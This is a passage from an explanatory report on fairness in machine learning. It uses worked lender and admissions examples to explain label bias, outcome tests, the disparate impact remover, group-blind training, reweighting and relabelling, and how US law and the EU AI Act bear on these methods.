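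"We're all equal" has a second reading. The groups may differ at the time of the decision, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of the local school, so the decision-maker should treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But better measurement could refute only a claim of the first kind, such as that two groups repay equally often. It couldn't refute the claim that a college should disregard differences in schooling.

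Either wrong assumption causes harm. If the developer trusts biased labels, the model reproduces the bias. Friedler and colleagues point out that if the groups truly differ and the developer equalises their results, members of the better-performing group get worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, worked out which fairness tests suit which assumption. They argue that a good test should rule out disparity amplification, where a model's selection gap is larger than the true difference between the groups, without also ruling out a perfect model.

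| Test | If the groups are truly equal | If the labels are accurate and base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prevents amplification and permits a perfect model | Prevents amplification but rules out a perfect model |
| Equalised odds | Allows amplification | Prevents amplification and permits a perfect model |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

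The lender's model, which has an 18-point gap, illustrates the second row. If the labels are accurate, the true difference is 30 points, so the model doesn't amplify it. If half of B's good repayers are mislabelled, the true difference is zero and all 18 points are amplification, even though the model satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels.

Predictive parity requires approvals and refusals to be equally reliable in every group, but it does not limit the selection gap. Suppose the lender approved 84 people in A, of whom 56 would repay, and 12 in B, of whom eight would. In each group, two-thirds of approvals and three-quarters of refusals would be correct, yet the selection gap would be 72 points. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 points.

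They doubt that either assumption is exactly true, so they add a compromise that treats some fraction of the recorded difference as real. A model then passes if its selection gap is no larger than that fraction of the recorded difference. If half of the lender's 30 points were real, the limit would be 15 points and the model would fail. If 60% were real, the limit would be 18 and it would just pass. This helps people state a disagreement about the model, because each can name a fraction, but the fraction has to come from outside the data. *Beyond Incompatibility*, a 2022 paper on trading off fairness criteria, describes a similar limit of its own method, which adjusts scores using the recorded labels and can't undo systematic errors in how those labels were measured.

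### Explained and unexplained differences

Another approach leaves the labels alone and looks for a legitimate reason for the difference between groups. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) divides the difference into a part that a relevant variable explains and a remainder, which it calls bad discrimination.

In their example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two programmes, medicine and computer science. Medicine is harder to enter, and 800 of the women but only 200 of the men choose it. The others choose computer science. Medicine admits 25% of the men who apply and 15% of the women, while computer science admits 45% of the men and 35% of the women. Overall, 41% of men and 19% of women get in, a difference of 22 percentage points.

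To find the explained part, they calculate the gap that would remain if each programme had admitted men and women at the same rate. For that rate they use the average of the men's and women's actual rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Women's overall rate would then be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, and men's would be 36%. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

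The split depends on that choice of common rate. Using the programmes' actual overall admission rates, 17% and 43%, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because bias against women lowers the overall rate of whichever programme women prefer, so some of the bias would be mistaken for selectivity. Their own average is based on a model in which biased staff give men a fixed bonus and women an equal penalty, and the admissions figures alone can't confirm that model.

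The Berkeley admissions of 1973, the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, are the standard real case. According to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the graduate school had 12,763 applicants, and it admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues investigated in 1975. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

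| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together these departments admitted 45% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 14 points (the percentages are rounded). Half of the men had applied to A or B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women had. Under the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues, the choice of department explains about 18 points. That is more than the whole gap, so the remaining difference favours women by about 4 points, and nearly all of it comes from department A.

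Smaller groups can still show differences when the overall unexplained difference is near zero. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) edited the Adult income data using one of the 2011 paper's methods, which removes the unexplained difference for one chosen variable. Afterwards, 97 of 376 subgroups still showed discrimination by the 2016 paper's measure.

### When the explanation is part of the problem

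Whether a difference is an error then depends on which variables count as explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that the variable "relationship" explains much of the income gap between men and women in the Adult dataset. But its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely encodes gender. Working hours are a more plausible reason for a difference in pay. The women in the data worked 36 hours a week on average and the men 42, though one could still ask why the women worked fewer hours.

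Bickel and his colleagues did not think that the departmental figures settled this question at Berkeley. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes them as writing that "women are shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. It argues that the outcome can be unfair because of whatever shaped the applicants' choices, even if the admissions decisions were unbiased. Some departments may also have had a reputation for treating women badly, in which case the university itself helped to shape the choices of department that are used to explain the gap in its admission rates.

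Another objection is that equal admission rates within a department don't prove equal treatment. Suppose a department discourages all but the most determined women from applying, so that 80 of its 100 female applicants are strong candidates, compared with 40 of its 100 male applicants. It admits 80% of strong men and 30% of weak men, but only 60% of strong women and 10% of weak women. Overall, it admits 50% of each sex, even though a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally strong man.

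The statistician William Kruskal raised this kind of objection with Bickel in the 1970s. He argued that comparing applicants within departments is misleading if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues find that later work on Berkeley has mostly ignored his objection. They derive a test that allows for such a factor, using inequalities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995.

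One test adds, for each department, the share of all men who applied there and were admitted to the share of all women who applied there and were rejected. If sex affected admission only through the choice of department, this sum can't exceed 100%. The department would then treat a given person the same way as a man or as a woman, so nobody could count towards both shares by being admitted there as a man but rejected there as a woman.

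The test is valid but very weak here. Among applicants to the six largest departments, 12% of the men and 32% of the women chose department C, so the sum for that department couldn't exceed 44% whatever its committee did. The other five departments have lower ceilings. The figures would therefore have passed the test even if every committee had rejected every woman. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that the inequalities are sharp, so no stricter test is possible without further assumptions. Excusing a university that admitted no women would require a far-fetched hidden factor. Few people would accept one, but they would be rejecting it as implausible, since the data don't rule it out.

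Researchers in causal fairness have a reply to the first objection, that department choice may itself result from discrimination. They draw a graph of what influences what and label each path from group to outcome as fair or unfair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes a version of the Berkeley graph in which the direct path from gender to admission is unfair and the path through department is fair. Someone who thinks the departments put women off can label the second path unfair too, which changes the calculation.

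This makes the disagreement explicit, which is an improvement on a list of control variables, but doesn't resolve it. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that a causal graph can reveal the route by which a disparity arises, but not whether that route is fair. The data-editing method in *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) doesn't need a causal graph drawn in advance, but its user must still make that judgement by naming the "admissible" attributes through which group membership is allowed to affect the outcome.

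A decision-maker who picks the explaining variable can explain away almost any difference, so it matters who makes that choice. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditioning on chosen variables can be used to game the system, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) discusses the work of legal scholars who would have courts decide case by case.

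### Evidence from outside the records

New evidence makes it easier to settle the factual part of the dispute, whether the labels are right. The most direct approach is to measure the outcome again, independently. The lender could draw ten of B's 70 unfavourable labels at random and check them against the applicants' bank statements. If half of B's good repayers were mislabelled, 30 of the 70 would be wrong, and the chance of finding no error among the ten would be about 0.2%. Even a million more records labelled the same way wouldn't reveal the error. The check works only if the second source doesn't share the first one's bias. Court records would be a poor check on arrest records, since the police decide who reaches the court.

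When the label is a human decision, such as whether to hire someone, researchers can test the people who make it by sending them applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes the best-known example, a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fake résumés to measure racial discrimination in callbacks. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, a randomised double-blind trial, university scientists assessed the same application with either a male or a female name and favoured the male applicant.

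Names are assigned to applications at random in these audits, so hidden differences in qualifications can't explain the result. This makes the audits strong evidence about the direct path from group to decision. They don't measure any other path, because matched résumés hold fixed the schooling and work history that discrimination may already have affected. They are also of little use on a group-blind model. The lender's model would treat any matched pair identically, whether or not its labels were wrong, so the audit should target the staff who produced the labels.

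The economist Gary Becker proposed outcome tests, which compare how often favourable decisions turn out well for each group and need no experiment. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than others do, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. But this inference can be wrong. In the running example, borrowers repay 86% of the lender's loans in A and 63% of those in B, so an outcome test would suggest that the lender favours B, although it applies one rule to everybody.

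This flaw is called infra-marginality. A double standard shows up in the applicants who are only just approved, but the test averages over everyone approved, including those far above the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police searches. Suppose some White drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Officers who search anyone above 10% apply the same threshold to everyone, but they find contraband in 75% of searches of White drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers.

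Looking at search rates as well doesn't remove the ambiguity. In another of their examples, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures are consistent with officers discriminating against red drivers by searching them at a suspicion threshold of 30%, compared with 35% for blue drivers. They are equally consistent with officers discriminating against blue drivers, with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones.

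Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model to estimate the thresholds themselves and fitted it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Stops leading to a search | Searches finding contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
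| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test would point to discrimination against all three minority groups, but the estimated threshold for Asian drivers is close to that for White drivers. In Raleigh, the two methods give opposite results. Contraband was found in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of White drivers, which suggests bias against White drivers. The estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

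Simoiu and colleagues give reasons to prefer their estimate in Raleigh but admit that it is hard to be sure. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns (the average level of suspicion, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. To estimate all three, the researchers assume a particular family of curves and assume that race shifts the curve in the same way in every department. The model reproduces the observed rates closely, and the result for Black and Hispanic drivers is consistent across nearly all departments, so it deserves some weight, but it depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully verify from the stop records. All outcome tests also rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. If B's labels were wrong in the way described earlier, the true repayment rate on its loans would be 79%, not 63%.

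A lender with selective labels can also estimate the missing outcomes by approving some rejected applicants at random. In the earlier example, staff demanded a guarantor from applicants in group B and approved only 14 of them. Of those 14, 12 repaid, and 18 of the other 86 would have repaid. If the lender approved a random half of the 86, it could expect about nine of those 43 to repay, or 21%. At that rate, roughly 18 of all 86 would repay. Adding the 12 who did repay gives 30 of the 100 applicants, which matches the true base rate of 30%.

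Random approval would produce about 34 bad loans, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. A smaller random sample would produce fewer bad loans but give a rougher estimate, and a parole board can hardly release prisoners at random. Random approval also only fills in missing outcomes and doesn't correct those recorded wrongly. If staff record late payments more harshly in group B, they will do the same to the 43 new borrowers, and the lender will still need the bank statements.

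## Does hiding group membership from the model close the gap?

Deleting the column that records race or sex is the simplest change a developer can make to the training data. It would change nothing for the lender, whose model never had that column and whose approval rates still differ by 18 points. It usually achieves little elsewhere, because other features reveal much of what the column contained, and the features that help predict the outcome are often more common in one group than in the other.

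Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, trained group-blind models on five public data sets. In the Adult income data, women had the favourable label 0.36 times as often as men, and the group-blind model predicted it for them 0.31 times as often. In two of the other four data sets, the ratio between the groups was closer to 1 in the predictions than in the labels. In another it was further from 1, and in the last it was unchanged.

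*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) uses the term suppression for a more thorough version, which also deletes the features that correlate strongly with the group. The lender has only one feature. It is a proxy for the group, since 56 people in A have it and only 38 in B, but it is also the lender's only evidence of who will repay. Without it, the lender would have to treat all 200 applicants alike. Refusing everyone would close the gap, but the lender would be right about 110 applicants instead of 160. Deleting a proxy does little harm to accuracy only if the proxy has little to do with the outcome, and features such as income or work experience are informative about both the outcome and group membership.

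Hiding group membership can even hurt the people it is meant to protect. Wu and colleagues repeat an example from Cynthia Dwork and her coauthors, in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership may look for talent in finance and so pick the less talented members of the minority.

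### How much the other features reveal

A developer can measure the strength of the proxies by training a second model to predict each person's group from the remaining features, as Ceccon and colleagues did for the data sets described earlier. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) scores the second model by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. Guessing by coin toss gives 50%. For the lender, the best guess is that people with the feature belong to A and people without it belong to B. This is wrong for 44 people in A and 38 in B, so the balanced error rate is 41%.

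That figure also limits how large the selection gap can be. Any approval rule doubles as a guess about the group, if we guess A for everyone it approves and B for everyone it refuses. The guess is wrong for the refused members of A and the approved members of B, so

balanced error rate = (1 − selection gap) / 2.

If nobody can use these features to guess the group with an error rate below 41%, no model that uses them can have a gap of more than 18 points in A's favour. The lender's model is already at this limit. An error rate of 41% is not much better than a coin toss, so a large gap requires little information about the group.

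Feldman and colleagues use this relationship to test whether a data set could lead to a breach of the four-fifths rule. No model can breach it if the lowest achievable error rate is above

1/2 − (selection rate of the disadvantaged group) / 8.

With a selection rate of 38% in group B, the threshold is about 45%, so the lender's data fail the test. When a model selects few people, almost any data set will fail. At a selection rate of 2%, the threshold is 49.75%, so a breach is possible even if the features predict group membership only slightly better than chance. A pass is only as reliable as the second model, since a weak one can miss proxies that a stronger decision model would use.

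### Moving both groups onto one scale

Instead of deleting a useful feature, a developer can edit it. The best-known method is the disparate impact remover, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It leaves the labels alone and treats each numerical feature as follows:

1. Rank the people within each group, so that everyone has a percentile among their own group.
2. For each percentile, look up the value in every group and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
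3. Replace each person's value with the median for their percentile.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their own group's average, so both get a new score of 625. No one can infer a person's sex from the new score, but the ranking within each sex is unchanged.

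The developer can also repair the data partly, using a parameter between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − parameter) × original value + parameter × fully repaired value.

At 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. A variant of the method moves people part of the way in rank instead of value. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, though the two versions gave similar results in tests.

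The model that uses the repaired data doesn't use group membership, but the repair itself requires the group of everyone in the training data and of every new applicant, whose features must be repaired too. A cut-off of 625 on the repaired scores admits men with original scores of at least 500 and women with at least 750. So with a single feature, the remover does the same thing as setting a separate cut-off for each group.

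The remover edits each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose half of group A have both a car and a mortgage and the other half have neither, while half of group B have only a car and the other half have only a mortgage. Half of each group has a car and half has a mortgage, so the remover changes neither feature, yet the two together identify everyone's group. The method also needs features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped all unordered categories. In Adult, that would include the "relationship" column, which largely encodes sex.

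They then trained a support vector machine on the repaired data and measured the impact ratio in its predictions for people outside the training data. In both the Adult and German credit data, the ratio was below 0.8 before the repair, and enough repair raised it above 0.8. Some partial repairs gave the disadvantaged group the higher selection rate.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between data sets. Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of favourable and unfavourable labels that the model predicts correctly. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% in Adult, but from about 72% to 50% in the German data, which is no better than random guessing. They suspect that the data sets themselves explain the difference. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, a paper on credit scoring, write that full repair greatly reduces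 the predictive power of any model trained on the repaired data, which fits the German result but not the Adult one. Repairing Adult for both sex and race reduced accuracy about as much as repairing it for only one of them, whichever reduced it more.

### Replacing the features altogether

Richard Zemel and his colleagues introduced learned fair representations in 2013. The method replaces each person's original features with how closely they match each of a set of prototypes, which work like typical profiles. An algorithm looks for prototypes that the two groups match equally often, that preserve as much of the other information as possible and that still predict the label. These goals conflict, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

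Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, compared this method with the remover and two others, using their benchmarking software, FairPrep. Their main results concern the labels in the edited data, before anyone trains a model on them. These are the figures for fair representations, which in this software also change the labels:

| Data | Favourable labels: original | Edited | Difference in base rates: original | Edited | Ratio of base rates: original | Edited |
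|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11,687 of 48,842 | 4,664 | 19.5 points | 4.3 points | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Compas | 2,795 of 5,278 | 161 | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| German credit | 700 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 points | 0 points | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the German data, the difference disappeared because every applicant got a favourable label, which leaves a model nothing to learn. In Compas, it shrank to less than a point because hardly anyone kept a favourable label, and the ratio between the groups did not improve. Oldfield and colleagues write that the method often removes all favourable labels in Adult and Compas. Their figures show that some remain, but they have good reason to doubt that the edited data are usable. Different weights on the three goals might have given less drastic results.

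Every figure for the remover's edited data was the same as for the original data. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the remover's edits are not enough to correct entrenched disparities. But the remover changes only features, so a measure based on labels would not improve however well the remover worked. The relevant test is a trained model's predictions, which Oldfield and colleagues report only for reweighting, covered in the next section. The predictions that Feldman and colleagues measured are much better evidence about the remover.

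### What group-blind training does within a group

A developer can also use group membership during training to penalise the model for a selection gap, then withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call this a disparate learning process. They argue that it does more harm than openly using group membership to make decisions, because a group-blind model can raise one group's selection rate only by giving higher scores for features that are more common in that group.

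Lipton and colleagues' first demonstration uses 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired purely on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of it and women about five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained with a published method for reducing the gap selected women slightly more often than men, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted long-haired men with too little experience to have got the job.

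The lender could run into the same problem. Suppose it wants to approve 47 people in each group, which keeps the total at 94. If it is allowed to use group membership, it can refuse nine randomly chosen people from the 56 in A who have the feature, and approve nine people in B who lack it. About 65 of the 94 borrowers would repay, down from 72, and nobody in B would lose a loan.

Suppose the lender can't use group membership but knows where applicants live, which is unrelated to repayment within either group. In one district, 12 people in A and three in B have the feature. In another, three people in A and 12 in B lack it. If the lender refuses those 15 people in the first district and approves those 15 in the second, it again approves 47 in each group, but only about 62 borrowers repay. Three people in B, each with a 63% chance of repaying, lose their loans, while 12 others in B, each with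 a 10% chance, gain one.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any chosen pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule selects the people in each group who are most likely to have a favourable label. This means using a separate cut-off for each group. Any other rule with the same rates would be less accurate because it would replace some of these people with others from the same group who are less likely to have a favourable label. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. It also defines accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels, so it is less reassuring when those labels are biased.

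The researchers also tested the argument on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender poorly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Even so, when the researchers applied the group-blind method, 43 applicants in the test half of the data lost their places. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

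Five women is a small number in a test set of about 4,500 people. The overall difference between the methods was also small at the same accuracy, where the group-blind method raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78 and separate cut-offs did barely better. But the group-blind method could not raise the ratio any further, while separate cut-offs raised it to about 1.0 with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

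The five public data sets show a larger advantage. The table gives the ratio of the rates at which the two groups get the predicted outcome. Some of these outcomes, such as defaulting on a credit card, are unfavourable, but the comparison works the same way.

| Data and groups | Ordinary group-blind model | Group-blind model trained to reduce the gap | Separate cut-offs at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
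| Income (Adult), by sex | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing, by marital status | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employees leaving, by marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Lipton and colleagues tested only one group-blind method, which relies on an approximation. In the credit card data, this method made the ratio slightly worse and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. A better one might come closer to matching the separate cut-offs, but the theorem means that no group-blind method can beat them if they are well estimated.

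Developers who must reduce a model's gap without using group membership also have a reason to add features that predict group membership and nothing else. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that, given the wider system of incentives, such models may amplify the injustice their developers want to reduce.

The hair-length objection largely doesn't apply to the disparate impact remover, because it uses each person's group and preserves the order of people within that group on each feature. But this means it lacks the blindness to group membership that makes the other methods attractive to lawyers.

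### Why developers edit data instead of setting separate cut-offs

Even if separate cut-offs are more accurate and easier to explain, much research goes into alternatives. In American employment, the main reason is that separate cut-offs are illegal. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests by race, sex or any other characteristic it protects. An employer that required a score of 500 from men and 750 from women would be breaking the law, whatever its motive.

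Discarding a test because of its results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had refused to use the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they disadvantaged minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, the legal term for intentionally treating people differently because of their group. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is circular, since an employer that tries to repair a disparate impact can commit disparate treatment.

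Changing the training data appears to avoid the problem. The developer uses group membership while building the model, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. Lipton and colleagues note that this resembles designing a fairer test in advance, which fits the *Ricci* ruling better than altering the results afterwards. Editing the data is also practical because the developer can use the edited data set with any training algorithm.

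The legal protection is weaker than it looks. If the other features fully reveal the group, a group-blind model can reproduce separate cut-offs exactly, and Lipton and colleagues argue that it should then be as legally suspect as a model that applies those cut-offs openly. They also say that the legal status of using group membership as an input is debated. The remover is even harder to defend legally, because it rewrites each applicant's features according to their group when a decision is made. Applied to hiring test scores, this looks very much like the adjustment that Title VII forbids. Feldman and colleagues note that their method resembles selection practices that have come under legal scrutiny.

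### Examining the data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, and high-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The article sets no maximum selection gap, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules don't define at all how a provider should meet these requirements.

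These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to the eight categories of high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, they will apply from August 2028. The data governance duties themselves are unchanged.

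To check whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing such information. The "special categories" of data under this ban also include religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which developers can use under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits this wider group to check for bias but does not require them to.

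The permission applies only where processing sensitive data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Parliament and Council rejected it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* also requires the developer to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The developer must restrict and document access, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

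These conditions suit a developer who audits a model or edits its training data once. They are a poor fit for the disparate impact remover and separate cut-offs, which require every new applicant's group membership for as long as the model is in use.

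## Can relabelling or reweighting the training data close it?

A developer can keep the features and change some of the labels, or change how much each record counts during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the standard methods: relabelling (which they call massaging), reweighting and resampling. Each produces balanced data, in which group and label are statistically independent. They reason that a model trained on such data will probably give the groups favourable predictions at more equal rates.

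The developer must know each person's group in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. In this respect, the methods are easier to use than the disparate impact remover.

### Balancing the lender's records

The lender's records contain 60 favourable labels among the 100 people in group A and 30 among the 100 in group B. Relabelling would work as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the original records and use it to score everyone.
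2. Work out how many labels to change in each group. The number is the difference in base rates, multiplied by the size of A and the size of B and divided by the total, or 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15.
3. In B, find the 15 people with the highest scores among those with unfavourable labels, and make their labels favourable.
4. In A, find the 15 people with the lowest scores among those with favourable labels, and make their labels unfavourable.
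5. Train a new model on the edited records.

Each group now has 45 favourable labels, and the total is still 90. The method picks people near the border between approval and refusal because changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least.

Reweighting, which Amsterdam applied to its welfare-fraud model, changes no labels. It gives each record the weight

weight = share of people in the group × share of people with the label / share of people with both.

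Half of the applicants are in A, 45% have a favourable label, and 30% are in A and have a favourable label. An applicant in A with a favourable label therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good repayers | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, bad repayers | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, good repayers | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| B, bad repayers | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

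During training, an error on a good repayer in B then counts twice as much as an error on a good repayer in A.

Resampling has the same effect as reweighting and suits training algorithms that can't use weights. The lender would delete the records of 15 good repayers from A and add 15 copies of bad repayers' records, then do the reverse in B. Uniform sampling chooses which records to delete or copy at random, while preferential sampling chooses those nearest the border.

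Reweighting may be easier to defend in court than relabelling. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) cites a concern raised by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst that changing labels could count as training on falsified data. Many developers don't edit the data at all. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 open-source projects that use fairness software and found that those trying to reduce bias most often put constraints on the model during training.

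### The lender retrains its model

Suppose the lender balances its records and retrains its group-blind model. The model's score for an applicant is the share of favourable labels among people with the same value of the yes/no feature, taking any weights into account.

| Training data | Score with the feature | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 17% |
| Relabelled | 88% | 7% |
| Reweighted | 77% | 17% |
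| Resampled near the border | 83% | 11% |

With a 50% cut-off, the best rule in every case is to approve whoever has the feature, so the lender still approves 56 people in A and 38 in B.

Relabelling strengthens the link between the feature and the label, because it starts by promoting the 14 bad repayers in B who have the feature and demoting the 12 good repayers in A who lack it. Reweighting leaves both scores unchanged. Among people with the feature, the weights change A's 48 good and 8 bad repayers to 36 and 11, and B's 24 and 14 to the same numbers. The totals are still 72 good and 22 bad, as in the original records.

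In the weighted data, the model approves 47% of each group. A lender that tested the model on those data would find no gap, although the gap among real applicants is still 18 points. Kamiran and Calders avoid this mistake in their experiments by changing only the training data and testing on unaltered records.

No other change to the labels or weights would help this lender much. With one yes/no feature, a group-blind model can approve everyone, nobody, the people with the feature or the people without it. Only approving everyone or nobody gives equal selection rates. The lender can get either result by giving every record the same label, so parity is always possible in this trivial sense.

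### When the boundary can move

The lender's case is extreme because its single feature puts every score far from the cut-off. With more detailed features, some applicants score near the cut-off, and a modest change in their scores can reverse the decision.

Suppose the lender has a credit rating instead of the yes/no feature, and the model is group-aware. Of the people who would repay, 60% have a high rating, 30% a medium one and 10% a low one. Of those who would not, 10% have a high rating, 30% a medium one and 60% a low one.

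| Rating | People in A | Score in A | People in B | Score in B | Score in both after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 90% | 25 | 72% | 83% |
| Middling | 30 | 60% | 30 | 30% | 45% |
| Low | 30 | 20% | 45 | 7% | 12% |

Before reweighting, the lender approves applicants with high or middling ratings in group A, but only those with high ratings in group B. It approves 70 people in A and 25 in B, a gap of 45 percentage points. After reweighting, it approves only those with high ratings in both groups. That lowers approvals in A to 40 and leaves B at 25, so the gap shrinks to 15 points.

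Reweighting changes the scores because it multiplies the odds of a favourable label (the chance of a favourable label divided by the chance of an unfavourable one). Each group's multiplier is the weight of its good repayers divided by the weight of its bad ones, which is 0.55 in A and 1.91 in B. An applicant in A now needs an original score of 65% to reach the 50% cut-off, and an applicant in B needs only 34%. Reweighting a group-aware model's training data is therefore equivalent to setting separate cut-offs, and it raises the same legal doubts.

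Even so, the gap doesn't close. Both groups now face the same standard, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. By the identity given earlier, the 30-point difference in base rates leaves a selection gap of (0.6 − 0.1) × 30, or 15 points. Reweighting has removed the part of the gap that came from treating equal ratings differently and left the part that comes from the base rates. The gap shrank because 30 people in A, including 18 who would have repaid, lost their loans, while nobody in B gained one.

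A group-blind model would have scored middling ratings at 45% from the start, so reweighting would have changed nothing. Reweighting can alter a group-blind model only if people with the same label tend to have different features in the two groups, so that the features act as proxies for group. Whether balanced data produce equal predictions depends on how group, features and label are causally related.

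### Results on real data

Real data sets often have many features and strong proxies, so balancing can narrow the gap much more than it does for the lender. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Adult income data, comparing men with women. One of their models predicts a person's label from the seven most similar people in the records. Its selection gap was 17.9 points after ordinary training and 0.1 points after preferential sampling, even though the finished model did not use sex. The gap for a decision tree that could use sex fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

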